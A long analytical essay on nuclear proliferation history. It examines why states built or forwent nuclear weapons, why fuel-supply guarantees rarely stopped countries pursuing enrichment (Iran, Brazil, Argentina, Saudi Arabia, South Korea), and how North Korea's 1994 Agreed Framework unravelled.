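South Africa founded its Atomic Energy Board in 1948 to regulate uranium, which it was already selling to the United States and Britain. In 1957 it signed a cooperation agreement with the United States under Atoms for Peace. According to South African History Online, the agreement brought the country its first research reactor, which started up in 1965 on highly enriched American uranium.

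The board's scientists studied explosives for mining, as the American Plowshare program had. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved building one peaceful device, according to *The ANC and Apartheid South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. The board finished its first device in 1977. The government canceled a planned test in the Kalahari Desert that year, and Armscor, the state arms company, then took over the work. South Africa eventually built six weapons, which it later dismantled.

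Officials disagree about when the explosives became weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* sets out their accounts:

| Source of the date | When the aim became military |
|---|---|
| F. W. de Klerk, president from 1989 | 1974 |
| IAEA inspectors who checked the program | 1974 |
| Waldo Stumpf, head of the Atomic Energy Corporation | 1977 |
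| Armscor officials | October 1978 |

If the government decided on a deterrent in 1974, the arrival of Cuban troops in nearby Angola in late 1975 can't explain the decision, but a general fear of isolation could. Other countries were already shunning South Africa over apartheid, and a coup in Portugal in April 1974 meant that friendly colonial governments in Angola and Mozambique would soon be gone. Engineering News' *Koeberg contract and SA's covert nuclear arms programme* attributes the weapons program mainly to this isolation.

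If the change came in 1977 or 1978, institutional momentum looks more important. The scientists would have been building a device for mining, and the government would have found a military use for it as the war in Angola made officials more anxious. Stumpf's date supports this account, but he ran the successor to the Atomic Energy Board, so he had some reason to present the board's early work as civilian. The inspectors had less at stake, which makes 1974 somewhat more believable.

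*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001) uses dozens of interviews with policymakers to examine security, organizational politics and international pressure, all of which could have contributed to the program. Organizational momentum best explains why South Africa had a nuclear explosives project, because the country faced no nuclear-armed neighbor and had little need for nuclear explosives in mining. Isolation better explains why it went on to build six weapons after Armscor took the project over from the scientists.

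### Agencies and scientists that held back

Japan's program began much as India's had. Yasuhiro Nakasone, a conservative politician, secured the first nuclear budget in March 1954, three months after Eisenhower's speech. He wanted a program under the prime minister's control that could turn quickly to weapons. But power soon spread to what Hymans calls veto players, people or organizations that must all agree before policy can change.

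Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, set up in 1956, was legally required to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Hymans calls this requirement a sop to public opinion, but the commission took it seriously. Hiromi Arisawa, a member for 17 years, said on retiring in 1972 that people had repeatedly asked him to permit basic research on a bomb and that "naturally, I always refused."

The electricity companies were another veto player. Japan's first power reactor was a British design that was good at making plutonium, which interested Nakasone. But it worked badly and the companies wanted electricity, so with support from the trade ministry they got American light-water reactors instead. In 1968 they also won legal ownership of their used fuel. By 2011 Japan had about 35 tons of separated plutonium, but most of it belonged to private companies, and at least 24 tons was in Europe. When Nakasone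 became prime minister in the 1980s, he made no serious attempt to change nuclear policy.

Hymans contrasts this with India, where a prime minister could decide almost alone. In his account, Bhabha was influential because he had only one person to persuade. Hymans grants that someone powerful must first want a bomb. He thinks leaders can usually overrule their scientists on major decisions, but then depend on the scientists' cooperation to carry them out.

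In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff are less convinced than Hymans that institutions keep Japan from the bomb, and see its policy as hedging. Japan's plutonium plants are consistent with both views. Hymans's best evidence is that the veto players also block moves away from nuclear energy. In July 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for Japan to give up nuclear energy, and the veto players stopped him within hours. But the American promise to defend Japan may explain its restraint just as well.

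In West Germany, politicians were keener on nuclear weapons than scientists were. In April 1957, as Chancellor Konrad Adenauer sought nuclear arms for the army, 18 leading physicists and chemists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, publicly refused to take any part in making, testing or using them. They supported civilian nuclear energy in the same statement. According to Gerzhoy, American pressure ended the government's pursuit of a bomb, so the scientists' refusal was probably not decisive, but it shows that nuclear expertise doesn't automatically create a lobby for weapons.

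Sweden's civilian company, AB Atomenergi, was closely tied to the military. In 1949 it agreed with the defense research institute to build reactors and a reprocessing plant that could supply a bomb if parliament wanted one, according to Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. Arms Control Wonk (2009) reports that by 1969 Sweden had most of the necessary facilities, except for reprocessing. By then it had joined the NPT, and its weapons experts had become disarmament experts. As in Japan, the nuclear establishment was technically capable but didn't get to decide whether to build a bomb.

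### Whether foreign trade made the difference

Solingen's theory, that leaders who depend on world markets avoid the bomb, fits some of these cases. Hymans attributes the Japanese trade ministry's lack of interest in weapons to its concern for foreign trade. Japanese reactor manufacturers had a similar motive by the 2000s, because a bomb would have threatened the nuclear exports they hoped to make. Apartheid South Africa, by contrast, was growing more isolated and had less to lose from additional sanctions.

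Sweden is a harder case for the theory. It was a trading nation throughout the two decades in which it kept the option of a bomb open, so trade alone can't explain why it gave that option up. It also had no formal alliance. In Japan and West Germany, American protection and foreign trade both favored restraint, so their effects are difficult to separate.

India shows that a country can depend on American aid and still resist American pressure over nuclear weapons. In 1966 it needed American grain during a famine, and President Lyndon Johnson approved shipments one month at a time. American officials also delayed the fuel contract for Tarapur for a couple of months, hoping to soften India's position on nuclear weapons. India still refused to sign the NPT two years later. By its 1974 nuclear test, India had less American aid to lose, because the United States had suspended economic aid during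 the 1971 war and India had expelled the American aid agency in 1972.

### Whether aid created the lobby

The dates make it hard to argue that Atoms for Peace created these agencies.

| Country | Agency founded | Early foreign help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1945 | Some scientists' wartime work in Canada | Order for a bomb test in 1958 |
| Sweden | 1947 | American heavy water | Kept the option open, then joined the NPT |
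| India | 1948 | British, Canadian and American help, mostly from 1954 | Explosives research from 1964, test in 1974 |
| South Africa | 1948 | American agreement in 1957 and reactor in 1965 | Explosive device approved in 1974 |
| Japan | 1956 | British and American power reactors | Commission refused bomb research |

All three countries that later built or exploded a nuclear device had founded their agencies before Eisenhower's speech. Japan's commission, founded afterward, turned down bomb research. Five countries are too few to support a general rule, but France shows that an agency can become a powerful advocate for the bomb with very little foreign aid.

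Aid mattered more to what the agencies could do. Without CIRUS and the American reprocessing designs, Bhabha could hardly have told India in 1964 that a bomb was within reach. India might eventually have built its own plutonium reactor, as France did, but it was much poorer and would probably have taken years longer. The scientists' argument for a bomb would have been weaker if they had also needed to ask for the reactor.

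It is less certain that the weapons programs would have started without the agencies. France's governments changed so often that a bomb project would probably have stalled without officials who stayed in their posts. In South Africa, a frightened government could have ordered a weapon directly from Armscor, though the work would have started much further behind. In India, politicians and diplomats as well as scientists demanded an answer to China, but the politicians and diplomats had no other experts to turn to.

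The kind of lobby that aid strengthened may also have depended on who received it. In India, aid went to a secretive state agency that answered only to the prime minister. In Japan, much of it went to private companies that made their money selling electricity, and they used their influence to get reactors poorly suited to making bombs.

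## Offers of guaranteed reactor fuel, and why states still wanted their own enrichment

After American reprocessing designs helped India separate plutonium, suppliers tried to avoid repeating this by offering countries reactor fuel without the plants that make it. Several governments refused, or built enrichment plants anyway. Their responses help test the satisfaction claim. If a government wants enrichment only to run its reactors, a reliable supply of fuel should be enough, so a refusal suggests that it wants something more, though not necessarily a bomb. Acceptance is informative only if the government already had some interest in a bomb.

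### Why enrichment rarely pays for a few reactors

Enrichment is measured in separative work units, which represent the effort needed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. A 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor uses about 20 tons of low-enriched uranium a year, which takes roughly 100,000 units to produce. At an illustrative price of $150 a unit, the owner pays $15 million a year for enrichment. The reactor generates about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $470 million at 6 cents each. Enrichment therefore costs about 3 percent of the reactor's sales, so a country could save little even with a very efficient enrichment plant of its own.

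A country with one or two reactors would probably lose money on its own enrichment plant. Commercial plants serve dozens of reactors, which spreads the cost of development, staff and security. A newcomer usually has to develop its own centrifuges because suppliers rarely share theirs. It also still depends on imported uranium unless it has good mines of its own.

But a plant far too small to fuel a power reactor can be large enough for a weapons program. Starting from natural uranium, making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 5,000 units, a twentieth of what the reactor needs each year.

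Fear of losing foreign fuel can make an uneconomic enrichment plant look sensible. If a government sees a 5 percent chance each year that its reactor will stand idle for a year, the expected loss is about $24 million a year, which is more than its enrichment bill. But a stockpile is usually cheaper than a plant. A year's worth of finished fuel would probably cost less than $100 million, so at 10 percent interest, holding it would cost under $10 million a year. A government worried only about short interruptions should therefore prefer the stockpile, though one that expects an embargo lasting decades might not.

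### Independence, status and equal treatment

Governments also want enrichment for reasons that a guaranteed fuel supply doesn't address. Some see it as a sign of technical standing or national independence. Others object to a few countries making nuclear fuel while the rest must buy it. The NPT already separates the five countries it lets keep nuclear weapons from all others, and a fuel guarantee that requires buyers to renounce enrichment adds a second division. In *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, Nephew and Bowen (2025) think non-nuclear states are somewhat justified in feeling that a cartel controls their access to the technology.

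The legal argument is about whether the NPT's promise of access to peaceful technology covers enrichment, which it doesn't mention by name. NPEC's *Actually, the NPT Doesn’t Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* points out that some governments tried and failed to include a right to the whole fuel cycle in the treaty. But officials in the George W. Bush and Obama administrations publicly conceded that Iran had such a right, which made it harder to persuade Iran otherwise.

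A government could have any of these motives without wanting a bomb, but one that wants a bomb, or the option to build one, could also cite them as a pretext. Looking at what governments did when their circumstances changed helps tell these cases apart.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina tried to avoid dependence on American fuel from the start. In 1968 it ordered a West German power reactor that ran on natural uranium, although American light-water reactors were available. Brazil chose an American light-water reactor and American enriched uranium. Then in 1974 the United States stopped signing new enrichment contracts because it had already committed the capacity of its plants.

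The following year Brazil agreed to buy two to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) quotes a CIA report that Brazil chose West Germany "primarily because Bonn was willing to provide a uranium enrichment plant". American supply problems were only part of the reason. Brazil had already asked the United States for enrichment technology without success. Its military government also overestimated how much electricity the country would need, and wanted prestige, independence and a way to overtake Argentina's nuclear program.

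The United States pressured West Germany but didn't stop the sale. The German enrichment process worked badly, and rising costs delayed the reprocessing plant indefinitely. Meanwhile, Brazil's armed forces ran a secret program outside international safeguards, and in 1987 the government announced that Brazil had mastered enrichment.

In 1978 the United States began requiring importers to accept full safeguards. Argentina refused, and the United States cut off enriched uranium for Argentine research reactors. That year Argentina secretly began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and it announced the plant in 1983. Argentine officials said they built it because of the cut-off. This is plausible, since the research reactors needed enriched fuel, but the secrecy and Argentina's rivalry with Brazil made other governments suspect a military purpose.

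So American restrictions, though intended to slow the spread of weapons, probably encouraged both countries to make their own fuel. The restrictions also gave officials who already wanted enrichment a good argument for it.

The later history of Argentina and Brazil shows that a government can give up the weapons option and still want enrichment. After civilian governments replaced the military ones, both countries renounced nuclear explosives, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. Both had joined the NPT by 1998. Neither gave up enrichment, and Brazil opened a commercial plant at Resende in 2006 although it had only two power reactors. They seem to have given up the weapons option because of better relations and political change at home, since nobody had offered them a new fuel guarantee.

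### Iran under the Shah

The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967. In the 1970s the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, planned 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power and expected to buy six to eight American reactors. According to Cleary, he reportedly predicted in a Paris interview after India's 1974 nuclear test that Iran would "without any doubt" get the bomb, and sooner than people expected.

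American negotiators worried mainly about reprocessing. They told Iran that they would look more favorably on a reprocessing plant if other countries shared in running it. Iran rejected the idea in 1975. Cleary quotes the American ambassador's report that the Iranians resented it as a way to impose international control. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, supported multinational plants in public but privately called the concept a "fraud". He reasoned that if the host country expelled its foreign partner, the partner might not protest for fear of damaging its other interests.

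The Ford administration then offered to buy back the used fuel and supply fresh fuel in its place. Iran refused this too, even though the draft agreement would have let it reprocess the fuel if the United States chose not to buy it. Iran's position softened after Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 and took a harder line. In 1978 negotiators initialed an agreement that ruled out reprocessing American fuel in Iran, but the revolution came before anyone signed it. Iran had conceded more under a tougher American policy than in response to earlier offers. It may have wanted the technology just as much, however, and American scientists had become suspicious of a large nuclear research center it was planning at Isfahan.

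Iran had also tried to secure enriched uranium by investing abroad. In 1975 it acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a company building a large enrichment plant in France, and lent about $1 billion for the plant's construction. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear program and stopped its Eurodif payments. When Iran later asked for uranium, France refused. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991, and Iran kept its stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

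Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign promises are worthless, although Iran stopped paying first. Still, owning part of a foreign plant did not guarantee access to its enriched uranium, and Iran had similar trouble elsewhere. The United States stopped supplying the Tehran reactor after the revolution, though Argentina eventually provided new fuel, and West German builders left the Bushehr power plant unfinished.

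### Offers to Iran from 2005 to 2015

Iran began secret centrifuge work in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iraq, and later bought designs from the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. An exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. According to American intelligence agencies and the IAEA, Iran also had an organized weapons program until 2003, so every later fuel offer went to a government that had recently worked on a bomb.

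| Year | Main benefits offered | Main condition | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Assured fuel and help with civil reactors | Give up making its own fuel | Refused |
| 2006 | Light-water reactors, a share in a Russian enrichment plant and a five-year fuel reserve | Suspend enrichment | Refused |
| 2009 | Fuel for the Tehran research reactor | Send most of its enriched uranium abroad first | Accepted in principle, then backed out |
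| 2015 | Relief from sanctions | Limit enrichment and accept more inspection | Accepted |
| 2025 | Help with power reactors and fuel from a regional consortium | Eventually stop its own enrichment | Refused |
| 2026 | Free fuel, relief from sanctions and investment | Stop enrichment and dismantle its plants | Refused, but offered a pause and limits |

Britain, France and Germany made the 2005 offer while Iran was temporarily suspending enrichment. Iran rejected it within days and resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The larger 2006 offer, which the United States, Russia and China joined, included a fuel reserve intended to protect Iran from supply interruptions. Iran again refused to suspend enrichment, although a government that feared only a temporary cut-off should have found this offer attractive.

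The clearest test of such offers was at Bushehr, where Russia had agreed in 1995 to finish Iran's power plant. Russia later contracted to supply the fuel and take back the used fuel, and it delivered the first load between December 2007 and January 2008. President Bush said that Iran no longer needed to enrich uranium. Iran replied that it wanted fuel for other reactors it planned to build, and it kept enriching. Iran had some reason to doubt the Russian supply, which arrived after years of delays that Russia blamed partly on late payments. Even so, Iran's only power reactor now had fuel, and no other reactor close to completion needed uranium from the enrichment plant at Natanz.

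The 2009 offer was to supply fuel for the Tehran reactor, which made medical isotopes and was running short. Iran would have sent about 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and France would have made the fuel. Iranian politicians across several factions attacked the deal, and Iran asked to swap the uranium for the fuel simultaneously on its own soil. That was a reasonable request from a buyer that feared being cheated, given what happened with Eurodif, but it would also have let Iran keep its uranium for longer. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent itself.

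The 2015 agreement succeeded partly because the other governments stopped demanding zero enrichment. Iran could run 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at Natanz and enrich to 3.67 percent. These machines could produce about 4,500 separative work units a year, less than 5 percent of what the Bushehr reactor needed. Iran accepted severe limits in exchange for sanctions relief but kept a plant that was almost useless for fueling power reactors. It wanted to preserve the technology, the principle that it could enrich, or the option of a weapon, and the agreement partly preserved all three.

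Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 although Iran was complying with it. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the next year, and by June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. No Iranian power reactor could use this material, but with further enrichment it could have been enough for about ten bombs. Fear of losing fuel can't explain that stockpile. Iran may have wanted leverage for new negotiations, an option to build weapons, or both.

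### The consortium proposal, the strikes and the talks of 2026

In May 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff proposed that Iran join a regional enrichment consortium, whose other members might include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reported that the United States would also help Iran get new power reactors. Iran could enrich at low levels until it started receiving these benefits.

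The location of the plant mattered more to Iran than its output. A senior Iranian official quoted in Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) said a consortium might be worth considering if it were based in Iran but was "doomed to fail" elsewhere. On June 4 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ruled out ending domestic enrichment. He asked why Iran should be "dependent on others", according to Fowler, Dicker and Zhang in *Iran and US talk nuclear*. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites later that month.

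The two governments held three more rounds of talks in early 2026. Witkoff said Iran rejected his offer of free fuel for its research reactors as "an assault on our dignity". He took the refusal as a sign that "all they really wanted to do was enrich". According to Iran International, the White House said its broader offer included sanctions relief and American investment in a joint civil program if Iran permanently dismantled its enrichment facilities.

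In a February 26 counteroffer, Iran proposed pausing enrichment for several years and then resuming at up to 20 percent to fuel planned research reactors, according to Davenport's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026). Iran also offered not to accumulate enriched uranium gas and to dilute its 60 percent material. Davenport thinks the reactor plan was probably too ambitious and the proposal too weak to prevent a weapon, but sees it as an opening position. American officials cited in The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026) said Iran had offered political concessions while keeping the "building blocks" of a bomb.

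Two days after the counteroffer, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A ceasefire began on April 8, and in June the United States and Iran agreed to negotiate a final settlement within 60 days. The deadline passed on August 17 without one. In November a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Tehran had made a new nuclear proposal but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands (*Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). The same month, Iran's security chief said the country wouldn't send "a single atom" of its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). As of December 6, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran remained open to talks if it saw sincere American intentions (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

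Iran's refusals don't prove that it had decided to build a bomb. Before the February attack, the IAEA saw no organized weapons program, and the American threat assessment published in March contained no finding that Iran had decided to build one. Hedging fits the whole record better than either a fuel shortage or a rush to a bomb. National pride and distrust were probably real motives too, and they made the hedge easier to defend at home. Being attacked twice during negotiations must have strengthened the case for keeping it.

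### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has tried to make supply guarantees more credible by putting fuel under international control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, proposed a fuel bank in 2006 and pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. Governments contributed about $100 million more. The bank opened at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, in 2017 and received its uranium two years later. It holds 90 tons of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the first full load of one large light-water reactor.

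A country with a good safeguards record can buy fuel from the bank at market prices if a political dispute interrupts its normal supply. It doesn't have to give up enrichment, a condition many developing countries had opposed because they suspected that the bank was a way to take away their rights.

No country appears to have drawn on the bank or renounced enrichment because of it. The bank is meant for emergencies, so it may be working even if nobody uses it, and it never required countries to renounce enrichment. But the lack of any visible effect on enrichment plans suggests that few governments wanted their own enrichment only because they lacked a fuel guarantee.

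Cleary's explanation, given before the bank existed, was that most countries can already buy as much reactor fuel as they need on the open market, so an assurance of supply "has not assured the commodity in demand". The bank also supplies only uranium, which a manufacturer must still turn into fuel rods designed for a particular reactor. A country that has fallen out with its usual supplier may have trouble finding another company to make them.

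### The Emirates accept and Saudi Arabia holds out

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing and agreed to the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to more sites and information. American officials called these terms the "gold standard". The country then bought four large reactors from South Korea, and these now provide about a quarter of its electricity.

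According to Nephew and Bowen, the Emirates wanted to show that a country could have a large, modern nuclear program without either technology. Supporters of fuel guarantees had hoped for this result. But the Emirates had no enrichment plant to close and no known weapons program to abandon, so the agreement doesn't show that civilian benefits reduced a desire for the bomb. The government also made its promise conditional on no other country in the region getting better terms. Taiwan accepted similar limits a few years later, probably in large part because it needed American support against China.

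Saudi Arabia refused such limits for more than a decade. It plans to build two power reactors, and in 2023 its energy minister said the country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export. The commercial case looks weak. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) notes that an international survey described the country's uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

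Saudi leaders have also been unusually open about their interest in a weapon. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country didn't want a bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Cheap reactor fuel would not address that concern. Reliably ending Iran's ability to build a weapon might, and so might a strong American defense commitment.

In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that dropped both of its long-standing demands. Saudi Arabia doesn't have to adopt the Additional Protocol, and the two governments will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium there. If they agree to go ahead with an American-supplied plant, it could enrich to 5 percent at first and to 20 percent after another study. Trump denied that the deal allows enrichment, according to *US Signs Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*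 (Dalton 2026). The agreement doesn't authorize enrichment immediately, but it sets out a process that could lead to it.

The U.S.-Saudi agreement should take effect in December 2026, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), although Trump has said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognizing Israel. Saudi Arabia got better terms by holding out than the Emirates did by accepting, so the Emirates could now reasonably ask to reopen their own agreement. Iran has another argument, because Washington is demanding zero enrichment there while tolerating plans for it elsewhere. Mintz and Sharp (2026) criticize this contradiction in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*.

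### South Korea's weapons debate

South Korea has more of the civilian benefits of nuclear technology than almost any other country. It has more than two dozen power reactors, makes its own fuel rods and exports complete power plants. These benefits have not removed the desire for nuclear weapons. In repeated polls, around 70 percent of South Koreans have favored having them, and in 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly about the country's ability to build them.

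North Korea's nuclear weapons are the main reason for South Korea's nuclear debate, as Chevreuil (2026) explains in *Friendly Proliferation*, and doubts about American protection have intensified it. In a 2023 declaration, Washington promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, which calmed the debate somewhat. No change in South Korea's reactor program would explain why the debate intensified or why it partly calmed.

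The same concerns drove South Korea's weapons program in the 1970s. In March 1970 the United States told President Park Chung-hee that it would cut its troops in the country from 63,000 to 42,000. Park decided in December 1974 to pursue a bomb and negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant. The United States threatened South Korea's nuclear supplies and also threatened to withdraw its remaining troops. Cleary thinks the threat to withdraw troops mattered more. Park gave up the plant, which had come to endanger the alliance he depended on for protection.

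Pakistan, by contrast, refused an American offer of military help. In August 1976 the Ford administration promised it 100 attack aircraft if it gave up its own plan for a French reprocessing plant. The planes were closer to what Pakistan wanted than fuel would have been, but it had lost a war to India in 1971 and wanted an American security guarantee, which the United States wouldn't give. Pakistan had already started an enrichment program, so it still had a route to a bomb after France withdrew from the reprocessing sale in 1978.

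South Korea now wants enrichment too. In November 2025 Trump dropped long-standing American opposition, and the two governments are negotiating the scope of a program that won't use American technology. This request is easier to justify on commercial grounds than Saudi Arabia's. South Korea's reactors, with a capacity of about 26,000 megawatts, need roughly 2.6 million separative work units a year, worth $390 million at the illustrative price of $150 each. The country also buys some of its enriched uranium from Russia, which it can no longer rely on as a supplier. An enrichment plant could be a sensible investment and still bring South Korea closer to a weapon, so the request alone is weak evidence of what its leaders intend.

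### Whether a more credible offer would work

Supporters of fuel guarantees can reply that governments have rarely received an offer they could trust, and Iran is their best example. Sina Azodi, a specialist on Iranian politics quoted by the Stimson Center, says Iran insists on enrichment partly because it found that other countries would not supply fuel. Davenport argues that Iran had no reason to believe Witkoff's promise of free fuel for life after Trump had abandoned the 2015 agreement and bombed Iran during negotiations. American fuel would also have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Witkoff doesn't seem to have explained how he would get one past Congress.

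This is a strong defense of Iran's refusal in 2026, but a weaker one for earlier years. Russia did fuel Bushehr, and the 2006 offer included a fuel reserve and several suppliers, but Iran kept enriching. Its secret weapons work before 2003 also suggests that it wanted more than reliable fuel. American officials distrusted Iran too, and doubted that it would use even a small enrichment program only for fuel. No supplier has found a way to make a promise that Iran believed, so the failed offers can't show how Iran would have responded to one.

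Nephew and Bowen accept that American offers have been too weak and propose better ones. They note that the United States has little to bargain with. The two reactors it recently completed in Georgia cost more than twice the original estimate, and Russia and China offer foreign buyers more generous loans. Their proposal has four main incentives:

- The US Energy Department would finance up to 85 percent of the cost of 2,000 to 5,000 megawatts of reactors for a country that agreed not to host enrichment or reprocessing.
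- The World Bank would support reactor projects in countries that accept the Additional Protocol, and might also ask them to buy their fuel services abroad.
- The United States, Britain and France would jointly promise enrichment and reprocessing services at market prices to countries that made a legally binding renunciation.
- American regulators would approve fuel exports for decades at a time instead of licensing each new load.

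The financing is probably the most valuable part. Most countries can already buy fuel, but many can't easily raise billions of dollars for a reactor. The joint guarantee and long licenses would make a cut-off less likely, because one government's change of mind would matter less. Britain and the United States currently have no commercial reprocessing to offer, so France would have to provide it alone.

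Nephew and Bowen suggest asking countries what they would accept before designing the final package, which would help show whether the benefits match the demand. They also warn that buying out a country's ambitions may work only before it has built expensive facilities, so the proposal suits newcomers considering their first reactors better than it suits Iran. Some of those newcomers may never want a bomb, in which case the money would pay for a promise that is easy for them to make. Saudi Arabia is a newcomer with a stated reason to want a bomb, but it can afford its own reactors, and none of the four incentives would protect it from Iran.

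## The reactors promised to North Korea under the 1994 Agreed Framework

In October 1994 the United States promised North Korea two complete power reactors if it gave up the plants it used to make plutonium. North Korea accepted the offer, which was far bigger than the fuel guarantees that Iran later refused. The deal, called the Agreed Framework, froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. But the suppliers never finished the reactors, North Korea secretly worked on enrichment, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

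### The plants North Korea offered to trade

North Korea had one working reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear center and was building two larger ones, of 50 and 200 megawatts. The working reactor could generate 5 megawatts of electricity and make up to about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016). All three designs used graphite and natural uranium, a combination well suited to making plutonium.

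North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 it reportedly declared that it had reprocessed damaged fuel once, producing about 90 grams of plutonium. IAEA inspectors concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times. GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998) recounts that North Korea refused to let them investigate two suspect sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The CIA thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

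In June 1993, North Korean negotiators themselves proposed replacing their graphite reactors with Western light-water reactors. The United States and North Korea came close to war before they settled the terms.

### What each side promised, and in what order

Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), North Korea had one month to freeze its three reactors, its reprocessing plant and its fuel factory, with IAEA inspectors watching. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Until the first one was ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the lost energy. Both governments promised to reduce barriers to trade, open offices in each other's capitals and eventually exchange ambassadors. The United States also promised to give formal assurance that it would not use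 or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

Neither government trusted the other to go first, so they divided the exchange into matching steps. A supply contract signed in December 1995 set out the details.

| American and allied step | North Korean step | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential letter of assurance and first oil | Freeze the plutonium plants | Yes, by early 1995 |
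| Sign the supply contract | Allow routine inspections elsewhere | Yes, by March 1996 |
| Build much of the first reactor, without its nuclear parts | Accept full inspection, including of past plutonium production | No |
| Start delivering the nuclear parts | Start sending used fuel abroad | No |
| Finish the first reactor | Finish sending the fuel and start dismantling the old plants | No |
| Finish the second reactor | Finish dismantling the old plants | No |

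North Korea could therefore keep its old plants and the used fuel from its small reactor until late in the process. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that this fuel contained 27 to 29 kilograms of plutonium.

### Who paid

The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and deliver the oil. South Korea agreed to pay 70 percent of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Japan would pay 30 percent at first and 22 percent after two years. Congress allowed no American money for the reactors, so the United States mainly paid for oil.

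The United States didn't budget enough for the heavy fuel oil it had promised North Korea. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year. But by July 1999, 1.9 million tons of oil had cost about $222 million, according to *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework* (Jones, 1999). At that average price, a year's supply cost about $58 million, roughly twice Christopher's upper estimate. Other countries were supposed to cover the difference, but by July 1998 they had given only $52 million.

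The United States eventually spent more than Christopher had forecast. By 2005 it had sent about $400 million in energy aid through KEDO, according to figures in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin, 2005). South Korea is still paying for its share. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project* puts interest on the reactor loans at an average of 74.2 billion won a year over 12 years.

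### How the exchange fell apart

The original plan was to finish both reactors in 2003, but they were late from the start. Workers broke ground at Kumho, on North Korea's east coast, in August 1997, and KEDO didn't sign the main construction contract until December 1999. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* records that excavation for the buildings began in September 2001 and that workers poured the foundations in August 2002.

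KEDO also often shipped the oil late in the first three years because it lacked the money. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998) records a July hearing on the problem. KEDO had by then delivered 152,000 of the 500,000 tons due that year, with about three months left, and was roughly $40 million in debt. In May, North Korea had warned of "unpredictably serious" consequences and begun maintenance work at its reprocessing plant.

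North Korea caused some of the delays itself. It spent months objecting to reactors labeled as South Korean, and the Arms Control Association thinks North Korea helped cause one missed oil deadline. On August 31, 1998, KEDO's main funders were due to sign their agreement on sharing the reactors' cost. North Korea fired a three-stage missile over Japan that day, according to a lecture published by ICAS, a Korean-American research institute.

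In 2002 the George W. Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korean officials reportedly admitted it and later denied it. KEDO stopped the oil shipments that December, and the rest of the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on January 10, 2003, and restarted the small reactor. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that North Korea then recovered 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium from the stored fuel, enough for five or six bombs at 5 kilograms each.

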